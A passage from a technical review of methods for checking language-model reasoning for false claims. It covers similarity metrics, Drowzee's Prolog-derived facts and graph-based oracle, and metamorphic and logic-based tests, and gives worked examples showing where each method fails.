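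| Version of the report | BLEU | ROUGE-1 (single words) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 23.8 | 65.6 | 92.8 |
| Strong paraphrase | 8.0 | 49.4 | 89.2 |
| Slightly altered findings | 83.3 | 91.3 | 97.9 |
| About half the findings altered | 60.5 | 78.9 | 95.0 |
| About 90% of statements reversed | 39.7 | 64.7 | 92.2 |

All three metrics score a report that is almost entirely false higher than a correct report in different words. The scores fall as the number of false findings rises, but they also fall as the wording of a correct paraphrase differs more from the original, because they mostly measure how much of the text has changed.

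In one example from Fu and colleagues, an altered report turns lymph nodes smaller than 1 cm into nodes larger than 1 cm, a normal heart into an enlarged one, and signs of COVID-19 into an indeterminate result. Most of the surrounding sentences stay the same, and BERTScore gives the altered report 0.97, higher than the 0.90 it gives a correct paraphrase.

The metrics do not always score the false report higher. In the impression section, which gives the radiologist's overall conclusion, BERTScore rates the strong paraphrase slightly above the reversed version, by 90.7 to 90.0, and ROUGE-1 does so by a wider margin, but BLEU still rates the reversed version higher. An automated check can tell the two apart. On the findings section, a pipeline of language-model calls that extracts each finding and compares it with the reference scored the strong paraphrase 96.5 and the reversed version 10.6.

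### Conclusions from negated evidence

Fu and colleagues deliberately altered the texts, keeping much of the original wording. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) used false texts that language models had written on their own. They collected 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and gave models the abstracts of the studies behind each one. The models wrote a conclusion for each meta-analysis, and a program compared it with the published one.

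In a second condition, every factual claim in the abstracts was negated. None of the seven models rejected the false evidence, and they wrote fluent conclusions based on it. Three language models also graded every conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

| Model | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | Judges, correct evidence | Judges, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
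| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For Gemini Flash 2.5, BERTScore falls by only 0.01 when the evidence is false, while the judges' average falls by more than two points. For five of the other models, BERTScore is higher for the conclusions based on false evidence. None of these BERTScore differences is meaningful, since the standard errors are between 0.010 and 0.013.

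The range is narrow partly for a technical reason. BERTScore could in principle vary between −1 and 1, but even unrelated sentences usually score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They take the average score *b* of a million random sentence pairs and replace each score *s* with (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.80, the scores of 0.855 and 0.845 would become 0.275 and 0.225. The gap would be five times larger, but so would the standard errors. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, but it cannot separate true conclusions from false ones.

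These texts are conclusions rather than full reasoning traces. A longer trace would contain more words that stay the same whether or not the evidence was negated, such as the names of diseases, drugs and patient groups, so there is little reason to expect a clearer result from full traces.

### A wrong answer made of the right numbers

Mathematics adds a different difficulty because a reference solution contains intermediate values as well as the answer. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) tested four models on Greek school and university entrance exams. In one question for 12-year-olds, Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies together. He gives her some, which doubles her number and leaves him with three more than she now has. The pupil must work out how many each had at the start.

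The correct answer is that Orpheus had 21 candies and Hypatia had 6 before the gift. Llama-3.1-8B answered 15 and 12, the numbers after the gift, and showed no working. Its answer had a BERTScore of about 0.70. The reference solution also contains 15 and 12, as intermediate steps, along with the same names and the word "candies". A score based on similar tokens cannot detect that 15 and 12 are the right numbers for a different question.

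Gemma-3-27B, the language model that graded the answers, gave this one zero, but its explanation was wrong. The explanation included the claim that 15 and 12 satisfy none of the conditions in the problem, when they add up to 27 and differ by three.

The averages show that this was not an isolated case. The next table gives both scores, as percentages, for the open-ended questions from the university entrance exams.

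| Model | BERTScore | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| KriKri-8B, a version of Llama adapted to Greek | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9 | 75.5 |

The two columns use different scales, so a BERTScore of 65.7 doesn't mean that Llama got 65.7% of the marks. The rankings can still be compared, and BERTScore ranks the judge's best model last. Kyriazi and colleagues found that the judge sometimes gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort, but that is too little to explain a gap of more than 40 points between Llama and Qwen.

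### When a similarity score is enough

Similarity scores are quick to compute and repeatable, and once the reference texts exist, nobody has to read or grade the outputs. Zhang and colleagues computed BERTScore for 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, and BLEU took 5.4 seconds. With the same software and settings, the same two texts always get the same score, whereas the output of a language-model judge can change when someone rewords the prompt or the provider updates the model.

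Similarity scores are enough for some jobs, either because the wording itself matters or because individual errors average out. A developer who has changed the software around a model and expects its explanations to stay the same can use ROUGE-L to find the ones that changed and read only those. During training, a sudden fall in the score can be a sign that the model has started to produce gibberish or the wrong format. Similarity scores can also be used to compare translation systems over thousands of sentences, where they agree fairly well with human rankings.

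Using several reference explanations for each question makes the scores fairer to paraphrases. For image captions, Zhang and colleagues compared each candidate with about five references and kept the highest score. But writing extra references takes more work, and they don't lower the score of a false explanation that closely resembles one of them.

Researchers with few resources still use overlap scores on reasoning. In *Resource-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA-3.2-3B*, Mansha (2025) trained a small model on worked medical explanations using Kaggle's free graphics processors. Mansha chose ROUGE-L as a first-pass measure because computing power was limited, and argued that it suits medical reasoning because it reflects the order in which an explanation unfolds. Mansha also acknowledges that ROUGE-L cannot fully capture logical consistency and may mark down a correct explanation that uses different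 terms.

The ROUGE-L score was 0.3052 both before and after training. Mansha attributes this to the short training run, the small dataset and the insensitivity of ROUGE-L, and reports that the trained model more often wrote out intermediate steps, such as naming the enzyme that a drug inhibits before describing the drug's effects. If the explanations did change, a match to four decimal places is a surprising coincidence, so an evaluation error is also possible. The score alone cannot show whether the medical reasoning improved, worsened or stayed the same.

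## Where do the reference facts come from?

A checker needs reference facts to find false claims in a reasoning trace. Experts can write these facts for each question, but this is slow, and they have to update them when the world changes. Li and colleagues designed Drowzee to avoid most of that labour. It derives facts from public databases and turns them into questions with known answers, including the one about Karbyshev and Bernacchi.

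### Collecting the facts

Drowzee gets its facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a companion database of structured facts. A program pairs each entity in nine categories, such as history, geography and health, with every relation on a list. It then retrieves all the triples in which the entity is the subject or object of that relation. After filtering, Li and colleagues had 54,483 entities and 1,647,206 triples, or about 30 triples per entity.

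By themselves, these triples support only simple questions, such as where Barack Obama was born. Drowzee makes harder questions by deriving new facts in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program consists of facts, such as bigger(horse, cat), and rules, such as this one:

bigger(X, Z) :- bigger(X, Y), bigger(Y, Z)

The symbol ":-" means "if", so X is bigger than Z if X is bigger than some Y that is bigger than Z. When a user enters a query, Prolog tries to prove it from the facts and rules. If the query contains variables, Prolog returns every combination of values that makes it true, and Drowzee turns each combination into a new triple.

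### Five rules for deriving new facts

In this table, *r*(*s*, *o*) means that subject *s* has relation *r* to object *o*.

| Rule | General form | Stored facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | If *r*(*s*, *o*), then "not *r*(*s*, *o*)" is false | Bob Dylan won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature | "Bob Dylan did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature" is false |
| Symmetry | If *r*(*s*, *o*), then *r*(*o*, *s*) | The novelist Haruki Murakami is different from the judoka Haruki Uemura | Uemura is different from Murakami |
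| Inverse | If *r*(*s*, *o*), then *r*′(*o*, *s*), where *r*′ is the reverse of *r* | Richard Brautigan is an influence on Murakami | Murakami has Brautigan as an influence |
| Transitivity | If *r*(*a*, *b*) and *r*(*b*, *c*), then *r*(*a*, *c*) | Honolulu is in Hawaii, and Hawaii is in the United States | Honolulu is in the United States |
| Composition | A chain of other rules and relations | Karbyshev took part in World War I, and so did Bernacchi | Karbyshev and Bernacchi took part in the same war |

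Symmetry adds no real knowledge and mainly serves as a link in longer chains. Composition produces the questions that take several steps to answer.

Each rule is valid only for some relations. "Is different from" is symmetric, but "place of birth" is not. Reversing it would produce the false statement that Barack Obama is the birthplace of Honolulu. Li and colleagues therefore keep a dictionary of symmetric relations. Prolog cannot detect a mistake in that dictionary, because it applies whatever rules it receives.

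### Turning facts into questions

Drowzee has a set of question templates for each grammatical type of relation. For a noun phrase, one template is "Is it true that [subject] and [object] share [relation]?" For a passive verb, one is "It is impossible for [subject] to be [relation] [object]. Am I right?" A language model then tidies the grammar.

The derived fact determines the correct answer. Drowzee can also create a second question by replacing a word with its opposite, which changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". Li and colleagues generated 7,200 test cases in this way.

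### Adding time

Many facts are true only for a certain period. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends Drowzee with metric temporal logic, a notation for stating when events happen and how far apart they are. The extended program stores a start year and an end year for each event.

One operator, "finally", is for events that are under way at some point in a future window. If an event lasts from year *s* to year *e*, and the window runs from *a* to *b* years after year *t*, the operator applies when at least one year from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* falls between *s* and *e*. This is true for every *t* from *s* − *b* to *e* − *a*.

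For example, the Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901. The statement "the era begins or still exists within 40 years" has a window from 0 to 40, so it is true from 1837 − 40 = 1797 to 1901 − 0 = 1901. The year 1800 falls in that interval, so the answer is yes.

The operator "globally" requires the event to be under way throughout the window, so it holds from *s* − *a* to *e* − *b*. The statement "the Victorian era is under way throughout the period from 30 to 50 years from now" is therefore true from 1807 to 1851. It is false in 1800, because 30 years later Victoria was not yet queen. Other operators express "in the next year", "until", "not", "and" and "or", and a question can combine several of them.

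The extended program generated 1,800 questions about time. One was whether the original *Ben 10* television series, which ran from 2005 to 2008, aired between one and three years after 2000. The formula gives yes only for the years 2002 to 2007, so the correct answer for 2000 is no. Claude 3.5 correctly dated the first episode to December 2005, but then placed that date between 2001 and 2003 and answered yes.

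### What does the proof guarantee?

Li and colleagues give a proof that their Prolog rules for time are sound and complete. These properties are defined relative to *H*, the stored history of events and their dates:

- **Soundness:** if the program returns an interval for a statement, the statement is true according to *H* in every year of that interval.
- **Completeness:** if a statement is true according to *H* in some year, the program returns an interval that contains that year.

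Together, these properties mean that the program derives the right consequences from *H*, but not that *H* is accurate. If *H* wrongly gave 1847 as the start of the Victorian era, the program would return 1807 to 1901 and answer "no" for 1800, and the theorem would still hold.

Completeness also depends on how the program stores intervals, because the published rule for "globally" uses one interval at a time. Suppose *H* listed Barack Obama's two terms separately, as 2009–2013 and 2013–2017. Neither term covers all of 2010 to 2016, so the rule would miss that he was president throughout that period unless the program merged the terms first.

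### False, missing and badly worded facts

The five basic rules also depend on the stored facts being true. Li and colleagues illustrate the negation rule with the triple (Haruki Murakami, won, the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016), which implies that "Murakami did not win" is false. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is wrong because Bob Dylan won that year. The same paper opens by using the claim that Murakami won in 2016 as an example of a language model's false answer.

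Missing facts cause a different problem, because Prolog returns "no" whenever it cannot prove a statement, whether the statement is false or the database lacks the evidence. Suppose the database contained Karbyshev's wars but not Bernacchi's. A query about whether the two men took part in the same war would return "no", and a tester who used that as the reference answer would mark a correct "yes" as an error.

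The 2024 version limits this risk because its questions start from facts that Prolog has derived, and it gets a "no" by contradicting such a fact, not from a failed search. The 2025 version is more exposed because one of its rules derives a negative statement from the absence of the positive one, and its temporal "not" covers every year outside the stored intervals. If an event is missing from *H*, the program treats it as never having happened.

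A fact in the full collection can also be missing from a query. Prolog ran into errors with very large numbers of facts, so Li and colleagues loaded only a sample of the entities. They list limited database coverage as a threat to validity and note that Drowzee can work with other databases. A larger database would have fewer gaps, but finding out how many reference answers are wrong would require checking a sample against independent sources.

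The English wording can introduce errors too. The "finally" formula gives the answer yes for the Victorian era in 1850, because the era was still under way. But someone who is asked whether the era "finally comes" within 40 years of 1850 could reasonably say no, because it had begun 13 years earlier.

Reversing a question is safe only if exactly one of the two statements can be true. In 2024, Li and colleagues changed a question about whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms (yes) into one about whether their symptoms are "totally different" (no). The 2025 version of this example drops "totally" but keeps the answer "no". Both diseases can cause weight loss, but only Crohn's disease inflames the bowel, so their symptoms overlap in part and also differ. A model that answered yes to both questions in the 2025 version would be right, but the oracle would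 count the second answer as an error.

### Comparing answers to related questions

A tester who has no reference facts can still compare a model's answers with one another. This is metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen introduced with colleagues in 1998. The tester starts with one input, the source, and changes it to make a second, the follow-up. A metamorphic relation specifies how the two outputs should be related:

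*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the program, *R*ᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and *R*ₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for *x* and −*x*. If it returns 49 for 7 and 48 for −7, the tester can tell that at least one result is wrong without knowing the square of 7.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness. Two answers that break the relation are evidence of a fault, but satisfying it does not prove that either answer is right.

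Li and colleagues also call Drowzee metamorphic testing, but they use the term more loosely. Drowzee's main check compares the facts in a single response with stored facts, whereas the usual definition requires at least two outputs from the program under test.

### Metamorphic tests and labelled answers

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and implements 36 of them. Some require the model's answer to stay the same after a change to the input, such as a paraphrase or a spelling mistake, while others require it to differ, for example after a negation is added. The paper tests three models from 2023 and 2024 on question answering, sentiment analysis and two other language tasks, using about 560,000 groups of related inputs.

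The source questions came from datasets with human labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare two oracles. The metamorphic oracle checked whether the source and follow-up answers were related as required. The labelled oracle checked the source answer against the dataset. The table gives the approximate share of groups with each combination of results. The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

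| | Source answer matches the label | Source answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Metamorphic oracle passes** | 53% | 27% |
| **Metamorphic oracle raises an alarm** | 11% | 10% |

In 27% of groups, the metamorphic oracle missed a source answer that was wrong according to the label. It flagged only 10 of every 37 wrong source answers. A model that gets a question wrong often makes the same mistake after a small change in wording, so the two answers agree.

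In another 11% of groups, only the metamorphic oracle raised an alarm. The source answer was correct, so any error was probably in the follow-up answer, which the labelled oracle did not check. The two oracles therefore check partly different things, so the table should not be read as a simple ranking of them.

Cho and colleagues examined 967 of the alarms by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. If that rate also applied to the 11%, about seven percentage points would be real faults that the labels had missed. The most common cause of a false alarm was changing the input too much or too little. In one case, a spelling mistake turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile", and the test still required the same answer.

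The labels also have problems. In relation extraction, where a model must name the relation between two entities, the source answer did not match the label in most groups. One reason is that a question can have several correct answers, but the comparison used only one label. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". Some of the answers marked wrong in the 27% were therefore probably right.

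### Asking logically equivalent questions

False alarms are less likely if the two questions are logically equivalent. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, starting with problems that consist of premises and a conclusion, each written both in English and in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if". A program changes the logical version by a rule that preserves its meaning, and a language model translates the result back into English. The model under test must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises, and it should reach the same verdict on the original and the reworded problem.

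One such rule is contraposition, which turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Given the premise that Tweety is a bird, either version implies that Tweety can fly. The first premise is false, since penguins cannot fly, but that doesn't matter because the test concerns only what follows from the premises.

LGMT has 20 kinds of change in four groups. The examples in the table start from the premises that all social media applications have chat or video features and that TikTok is a social media application. The conclusion is that TikTok has chat or video features. The last column shows how often the six models in the study gave two different verdicts.

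| Part that changes | Example | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A logical formula | Every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features | 24.8% |
| Names | Everything with property P has property Q or R | 33.1% |
| Set of premises | The premises appear in a different order | 16.3% |
| Conclusion | TikTok has chat or video features, or five times five equals one | 33.8% |

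Each model received 3,091 pairs of problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the two versions different verdicts in 20.8% of pairs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek Reasoner did so in 29.4%, the highest. GPT-5.2 was right about 73.3% of the original problems but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs, so some of its correct answers depended on the wording of the problem.

Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the reported inconsistencies and found five false reports, or 1.4%. Four came from faulty translations into English and one from misreading a model's output. Cho and colleagues found a much higher rate of false reports, 38%, but the two audits differed. GPT-5.4 screened Zhou and colleagues' 360 cases for translation errors, and people checked only the 54 it flagged. The true rate could be higher if GPT-5.4 missed some faulty translations.

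LGMT cannot detect when a model gives the same wrong verdict twice. Zhou and colleagues compared the verdicts with the dataset's labels and found that this happened in 9.8% to 29.4% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. The test also misses false explanations because it compares only verdicts.

### Generating fallacies

Another approach is to build examples of bad reasoning, so that the tester knows in advance what is wrong with them. For *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) first collected 502 Reddit posts with deliberately faulty logic, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?", and sorted them into 14 types of fallacy. Written as an argument, the meteor joke becomes "Since we always find meteors in craters, therefore craters cause meteors", which reverses cause and effect.

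The three most common types made up 79.7% of the collection and the three rarest only 1.77%, which is too few for a useful test. Xu and colleagues therefore built SmartyPat, a program that generates more examples in three steps:

1. The researchers write Prolog rules that capture the structure of each fallacy, and a language model supplies facts in the format that the rules need.
2. Prolog finds the combinations of facts that fit a rule.
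3. A language model turns each combination into a natural sentence, and the rule provides the label.

This method needs no large database, but its facts come from a language model. Xu and colleagues state that the rules produce the intended fallacy only if the facts are accurate. If a fact had cause and effect the wrong way round, reversing it would produce a true statement labeled as a fallacy.

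Xu and colleagues tested nine models on detecting whether a sentence contained a fallacy and on naming the fallacy's type. Models trained to reason at length were generally better at naming the type but often worse at detection, because they over-analysed sound sentences and found fallacies that were not there.

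## How does a semantic-structure oracle score a reasoning trace?

Drowzee turns the reference facts and the model's reasoning into graphs and calculates two scores, one for entities and one for relations. *HalluVault* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Drowzee paper that uses the system's original name, gives the procedure in pseudocode as Algorithm 3. The 2025 paper on temporal questions has a revised version of the algorithm with the same two scores.

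The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside responses in which the model declines to answer, and count them as correct.
2. Extract triples from the reasons in each remaining response.
3. Build one graph from those triples and another from the reference facts for the question.
4. Calculate the similarity of the two graphs, separately for nodes and edges.
5. Give a verdict that depends on which scores fall below 0.8.

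### From a response to a graph

Drowzee prompts the model to give the list of knowledge "in the form of declarative sentences and point by point". A program can easily parse this format because a sentence such as "*Avatar* came out in 2009" has a subject, a relation and an object.

Li and colleagues count "I don't know" as a correct response because it is honest and most refusals occur when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. This choice has a large effect on the results. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the first invents facts for the other 40 while the second declines to answer them, their hallucination rates are 40% and 0%. That is reasonable for a measure of false claims, but a model could also reach 0% by refusing every question. The algorithm also doesn't check the reasons given in a refusal, so a response that starts with "I don't know" and then lists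 false facts still counts as correct.

For the remaining responses, Drowzee extracts triples with Stanford OpenIE, a 2015 program that is "open" because it takes each relation from the wording of the sentence rather than from a fixed list. "Karbyshev was born in 1880" might become (Karbyshev, was born in, 1880), while Wikidata calls the same relation "date of birth". In 2025, Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o to extract triples from complex responses that OpenIE handled poorly.

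Extraction mistakes can lower a model's score. If a response contains "He was born in 1880" and the program doesn't link "he" to the person it refers to, the graph gains a node called "he" that matches nothing in the reference facts.

Because the same thing can have different names, Drowzee then treats two phrases as the same if they are identical or synonymous. It counts them as synonymous if the similarity between their Sentence-BERT embeddings is above 0.8. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT that produces one embedding for a whole phrase.

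Like BERTScore, this step has trouble distinguishing opposites and different years. One of Drowzee's derived facts is (Kuratowski's theorem, not proved by, Kurt Gödel). If "proved by" and "not proved by" are more than 0.8 similar, a trace containing the claim that Gödel proved the theorem matches this fact perfectly.

Matching by similarity can also make it unclear how many different relations a graph contains. "Fought in" might match "served in", and "served in" might match "worked in", while "fought in" and "worked in" are too far apart to match. The program needs another rule to decide whether to count these as one, two or three relations, and the scores depend on that count.

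### Two scores and four verdicts

Both scores use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in both. If *N* is the set of nodes in a graph and *E* is the set of edges:

- node score = |*N*(trace) ∩ *N*(reference)| / |*N*(trace) ∪ *N*(reference)|
- edge score = |*E*(trace) ∩ *E*(reference)| / |*E*(trace) ∪ *E*(reference)|

Each score ranges from 0 to 1. Two edges with the same relation name count as identical, even if they connect different nodes, so four "took part in" edges count as one distinct edge.

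| | Node score at least 0.8 | Node score below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Edge score at least 0.8** | Correct | Knowledge error |
| **Edge score below 0.8** | Inference error | Both kinds of error |

The value 0.8 is therefore both the threshold for matching two phrases and the pass mark for each graph score. These are separate settings with no obvious reason to be equal. Li and colleagues chose 0.8 after examining a sample of 270 responses.

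Li and colleagues' description is also ambiguous. They give the Jaccard formulas, but they also describe using Sentence-BERT to calculate the similarity of nodes and edges, which could mean that the program compares embeddings instead of counting shared items. They link to a public repository with source code and raw data. The calculations below use the published formulas, and the program may work differently.

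The method works well when a trace contains little besides the reference facts. In the Bob Dylan example from the discussion of word overlap, the reference nodes could be Bob Dylan, the Nobel Prize in Literature and 2016. If a trace gives the year as 2015, the graphs share two of four distinct nodes, so the node score is 0.5 and the verdict is a knowledge error. ROUGE-L gave the same false sentence 0.90. The true paraphrase "The 2016 literature Nobel went to Dylan", which scored 0.24 on ROUGE-L, could score 1 on both graph measures if the program recognised the entities and matched "went to" with "won".

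### Scoring the Karbyshev response

The smallest reference graph that covers both shared wars has four facts: Karbyshev and Bernacchi each took part in World War I and World War II. It has four nodes and one distinct relation.

The next table shows triples extracted by hand from the first five points of Llama2-7B's response. It uses one relation for both "fought in" and "served in" a war, and leaves out job titles and the cited news outlets.

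| Relation | Facts in the trace |
|---|---|
| took part in | Karbyshev: Chechen wars, invasion of Ukraine. Bernacchi: World War I, World War II |
| member of | Bernacchi: British Army |
| started in | World War I: 1914. World War II: 1939 |
| ended in | World War I: 1918. World War II: 1945 |
| born in | Karbyshev: 1960. Bernacchi: 1876 |
| died in | Bernacchi: 1974 |
| alive during | Karbyshev: World War II. Bernacchi: World War I, World War II |

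The trace has seven relations, one of which is in the reference graph, so the edge score is 1/7, or 0.14. It has 14 nodes, including all four reference nodes, so the node score is 4/14, or 0.29. The verdict is "both kinds of error".

Li and colleagues present this response as a knowledge error. As evidence, they report that the model responded normally after they supplied the relevant facts.

The oracle is right to flag the response, but the scores are low mainly because the trace contains extra content, not because it makes false claims. The trace includes every reference node and the only reference relation, but also ten other nodes and six other relations. The formulas treat the correct year 1914 and the false year 1960 the same way.

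Correcting Karbyshev's wars and birth year, and Bernacchi's branch of service and year of death, would make every triple in the trace true. But the edge score would still be 0.14, and the node score would rise only to 4/12, or 0.33.

Counting repeated relations separately wouldn't solve the problem. Four of the trace's 15 edges are "took part in" edges, and all four would match the reference, so the edge score would be 4/15, or 0.27. Even the edge from Karbyshev to the Chechen wars would match, because the oracle compares only the names of relations.

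### Truthful responses that fail

A much shorter response can also fail for adding true facts. This one is entirely correct:

- Yes. Karbyshev was born in 1880 and took part in both world wars.
- Bernacchi was born in 1876 and also took part in both world wars.

It has two relations, "took part in" and "born in", so its edge score is 1/2. Its six nodes include the four reference nodes, so its node score is 4/6, or 0.67. It gets the same verdict as the false response.

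With a larger reference graph, birth years would no longer count as extra. The next table compares the small graph with one that also contains both men's years of birth and death and the dates of the wars.

| Response | Small graph: edges | Small graph: nodes | Larger graph: edges | Larger graph: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B's response | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| The same response with every error corrected | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
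| Short truthful response | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

All three responses fail with either graph. With the larger graph, the false response scores higher than the short truthful one on both measures, because the short response leaves out facts that the question doesn't require and Jaccard similarity penalises omissions as well as additions. The corrected response has a good node score but fails on edges, because "member of" and "alive during" are not in the reference graph. The oracle labels this an inference error, even though all the response's facts are true.

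The 2024 prompt makes extra facts more likely. To show models how to respond, Li and colleagues included a sample response to the question about James Cameron and Barack Obama. The sample mentions that Cameron is a film director known for *Titanic*, *Avatar* and *Terminator 2*. A reference graph for this question needs only five nodes: Obama, Cameron, *Avatar*, 2009 and 2017. The sample adds three more, so its node score is 5/8, or 0.63, and it would count as a hallucination under that reference graph.

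### How many extra facts are too many?

Suppose a reference graph has *n* distinct relations. A trace leaves out *m* of them and adds *k* that the reference does not contain. The edge score is then (*n* − *m*) / (*n* + *k*), and the trace reaches 0.8 only if

*n* ≥ 5*m* + 4*k*

The node score follows the same rule. For a trace to pass, the reference graph must contain at least five items for each one the trace omits, four for each one it adds, and nine for each one it replaces with a different item. Passing therefore depends heavily on the size of the reference graph.

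For example, a reference graph might contain three facts about Bob Dylan: he was born in Duluth, he recorded *Blonde on Blonde* and he won the Nobel Prize. If a trace includes all three and adds that he plays the harmonica, the edge score is 3/4, or 0.75. The trace fails because the harmonica statement, though true, is not in the graph. The verdict is an inference error because the node score is 4/5, or exactly 0.8.

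If the reference graph also includes the harmonica, a trace with all four facts and the false claim that Dylan designed the Eiffel Tower has an edge score of 4/5, or 0.8. Its node score is 5/6, or 0.83, so the trace passes.

Some invented facts are even easier to miss because they repeat a relation that is already in the reference. A trace could contain all four facts from the small Karbyshev graph and add that he fought in the Chechen wars. "Took part in" is already a reference relation, so the edge score is 1. The Chechen wars are the only extra node, so the node score is 4/5. The oracle accepts this trace, even though it rejects a response with two correct birth years.

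### Who did what to whom

The sets of nodes and relations don't record which nodes each relation connects, or in which direction. For example, Drowzee's database contains the fact (Alexander Pushkin, killed by, Georges-Charles de Heeckeren d'Anthès). If a trace reverses the two men, its nodes and relation are still the same, so both scores are 1.

This can affect Drowzee's own questions. One test case asks whether the song "Baby Don't Lie" appeared before "Spark the Fire", and the correct answer is yes. A model could answer no and explain that "Spark the Fire" appeared before "Baby Don't Lie". Its answer and its reason are both wrong, but its graph has the right two songs and the right relation, so it gets a perfect score.

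The same problem occurs when a trace gives facts to the wrong people. Exchanging Karbyshev's and Bernacchi's birth years would leave the scores unchanged.

This loss of information is unnecessary because the extracted triples show which entity is the subject and which is the object, and the graphs keep the connections. The program loses this information only when it separates the nodes from the edges for scoring.

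### The final answer

The 2025 pseudocode uses the model's answer only to identify refusals. Its inputs are the response, the reference facts and the two thresholds. Li and colleagues' overview of the system also lists the reference answer as an input, so the program may include a check that the pseudocode omits.

The 2024 pseudocode is also unclear about which responses count as "suspicious". The function that selects them receives the reference answer, but the explanation mentions only removing refusals. If the function selected only wrong answers, the Karbyshev response would never reach the graph comparison, because its answer is right. If it removed only refusals, the reference answer would have no effect.

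The algorithm, as written in 2025, gives "yes" and "no" answers the same verdict when the reasons are the same. This is a serious problem for Drowzee, which often creates two questions with opposite answers from one fact. A model could list the right facts for both questions, answer "yes" each time, and pass both tests even though one answer is wrong.

Mistral-7B's response about the Canadian election had correct facts but the wrong answer, and Li and colleagues classify it as an inference error. But if the facts in the trace match the reference graph, both scores are 1 and the algorithm labels the response correct. It would flag the response only if the facts differed from the reference or included too many extra ones, and then it would also flag a response with the same facts and the right answer.

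In the algorithm, "inference error" means that the trace and the reference have different relation names. A false fact in the trace, or a true one missing from the reference, can cause this mismatch without any faulty inference. A faulty inference from matching facts leaves both scores unchanged.

The algorithm can also flag a faulty inference by accident, as with Claude 3.5's claim that the dates of *Ben 10* fall within the period from 2001 to 2003. If the reference graph contains only the start and end years, the trace adds one relation, "falls within", and one node, "2001 to 2003". Its edge score is 2/3 and its node score is 3/4, so it fails. A correct response with "falls outside" in place of "falls within" would get the same scores and also fail.

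### Possible repairs

Changing the cut-off wouldn't be enough. The next table gives the scores of four responses to the Karbyshev question, using the small reference graph. Recall is the share of the four reference triples that appear in the trace with the same subject, relation and object.

| Response | Acceptable? | Edge score | Node score | Recall of whole triples | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
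| Llama2-7B's response | No | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.50 | Right |
| Four reference facts and true birth years, then "yes" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Right |
| Four reference facts, then "no" | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Wrong |
| Four reference facts and the Chechen wars, then "yes" | No | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Right |

The only acceptable response scores lower on nodes and edges than two unacceptable ones. Any cut-offs low enough to accept it would also accept the other two.

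Comparing whole triples would fix the problem of swapped roles, because a trace in which Pushkin kills d'Anthès would no longer match the reference. The program would still need to treat "Pushkin was killed by d'Anthès" and "d'Anthès killed Pushkin" as the same fact. Drowzee already has an inverse rule for this, which it uses to generate questions.

Comparing whole triples by Jaccard similarity would still penalize extra facts. The response with the birth years has six triples, including all four in the reference, so it would score only 0.67. Recall avoids this penalty because it measures the share of reference triples that appear in the trace. The truthful response has a recall of 1, while Llama2-7B's response has a recall of 0.5 because it includes Bernacchi's two wars but neither of Karbyshev's.

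Recall works only when the program calculates it over whole triples. If it calculated recall separately for nodes and relation names, Llama2-7B's response would score 1 on both, because it mentions both men, both world wars and the relation "took part in".

Recall can also be low for a trace that contains enough facts to prove the answer. One shared war is enough to answer yes, so a response that mentions only the two men's service in World War I is sufficient, but it includes just two of the four reference facts. Prolog could list each set of facts that proves the answer, and the program could then accept any trace that contains every fact in at least one set. Here, one set would contain the two men's service in World War I, and the other their service in World War II.

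The third response in the table needs a separate check of the answer. The check requires no new data, since Drowzee derives the correct answer when it creates the question. The check would also catch the Canadian error.

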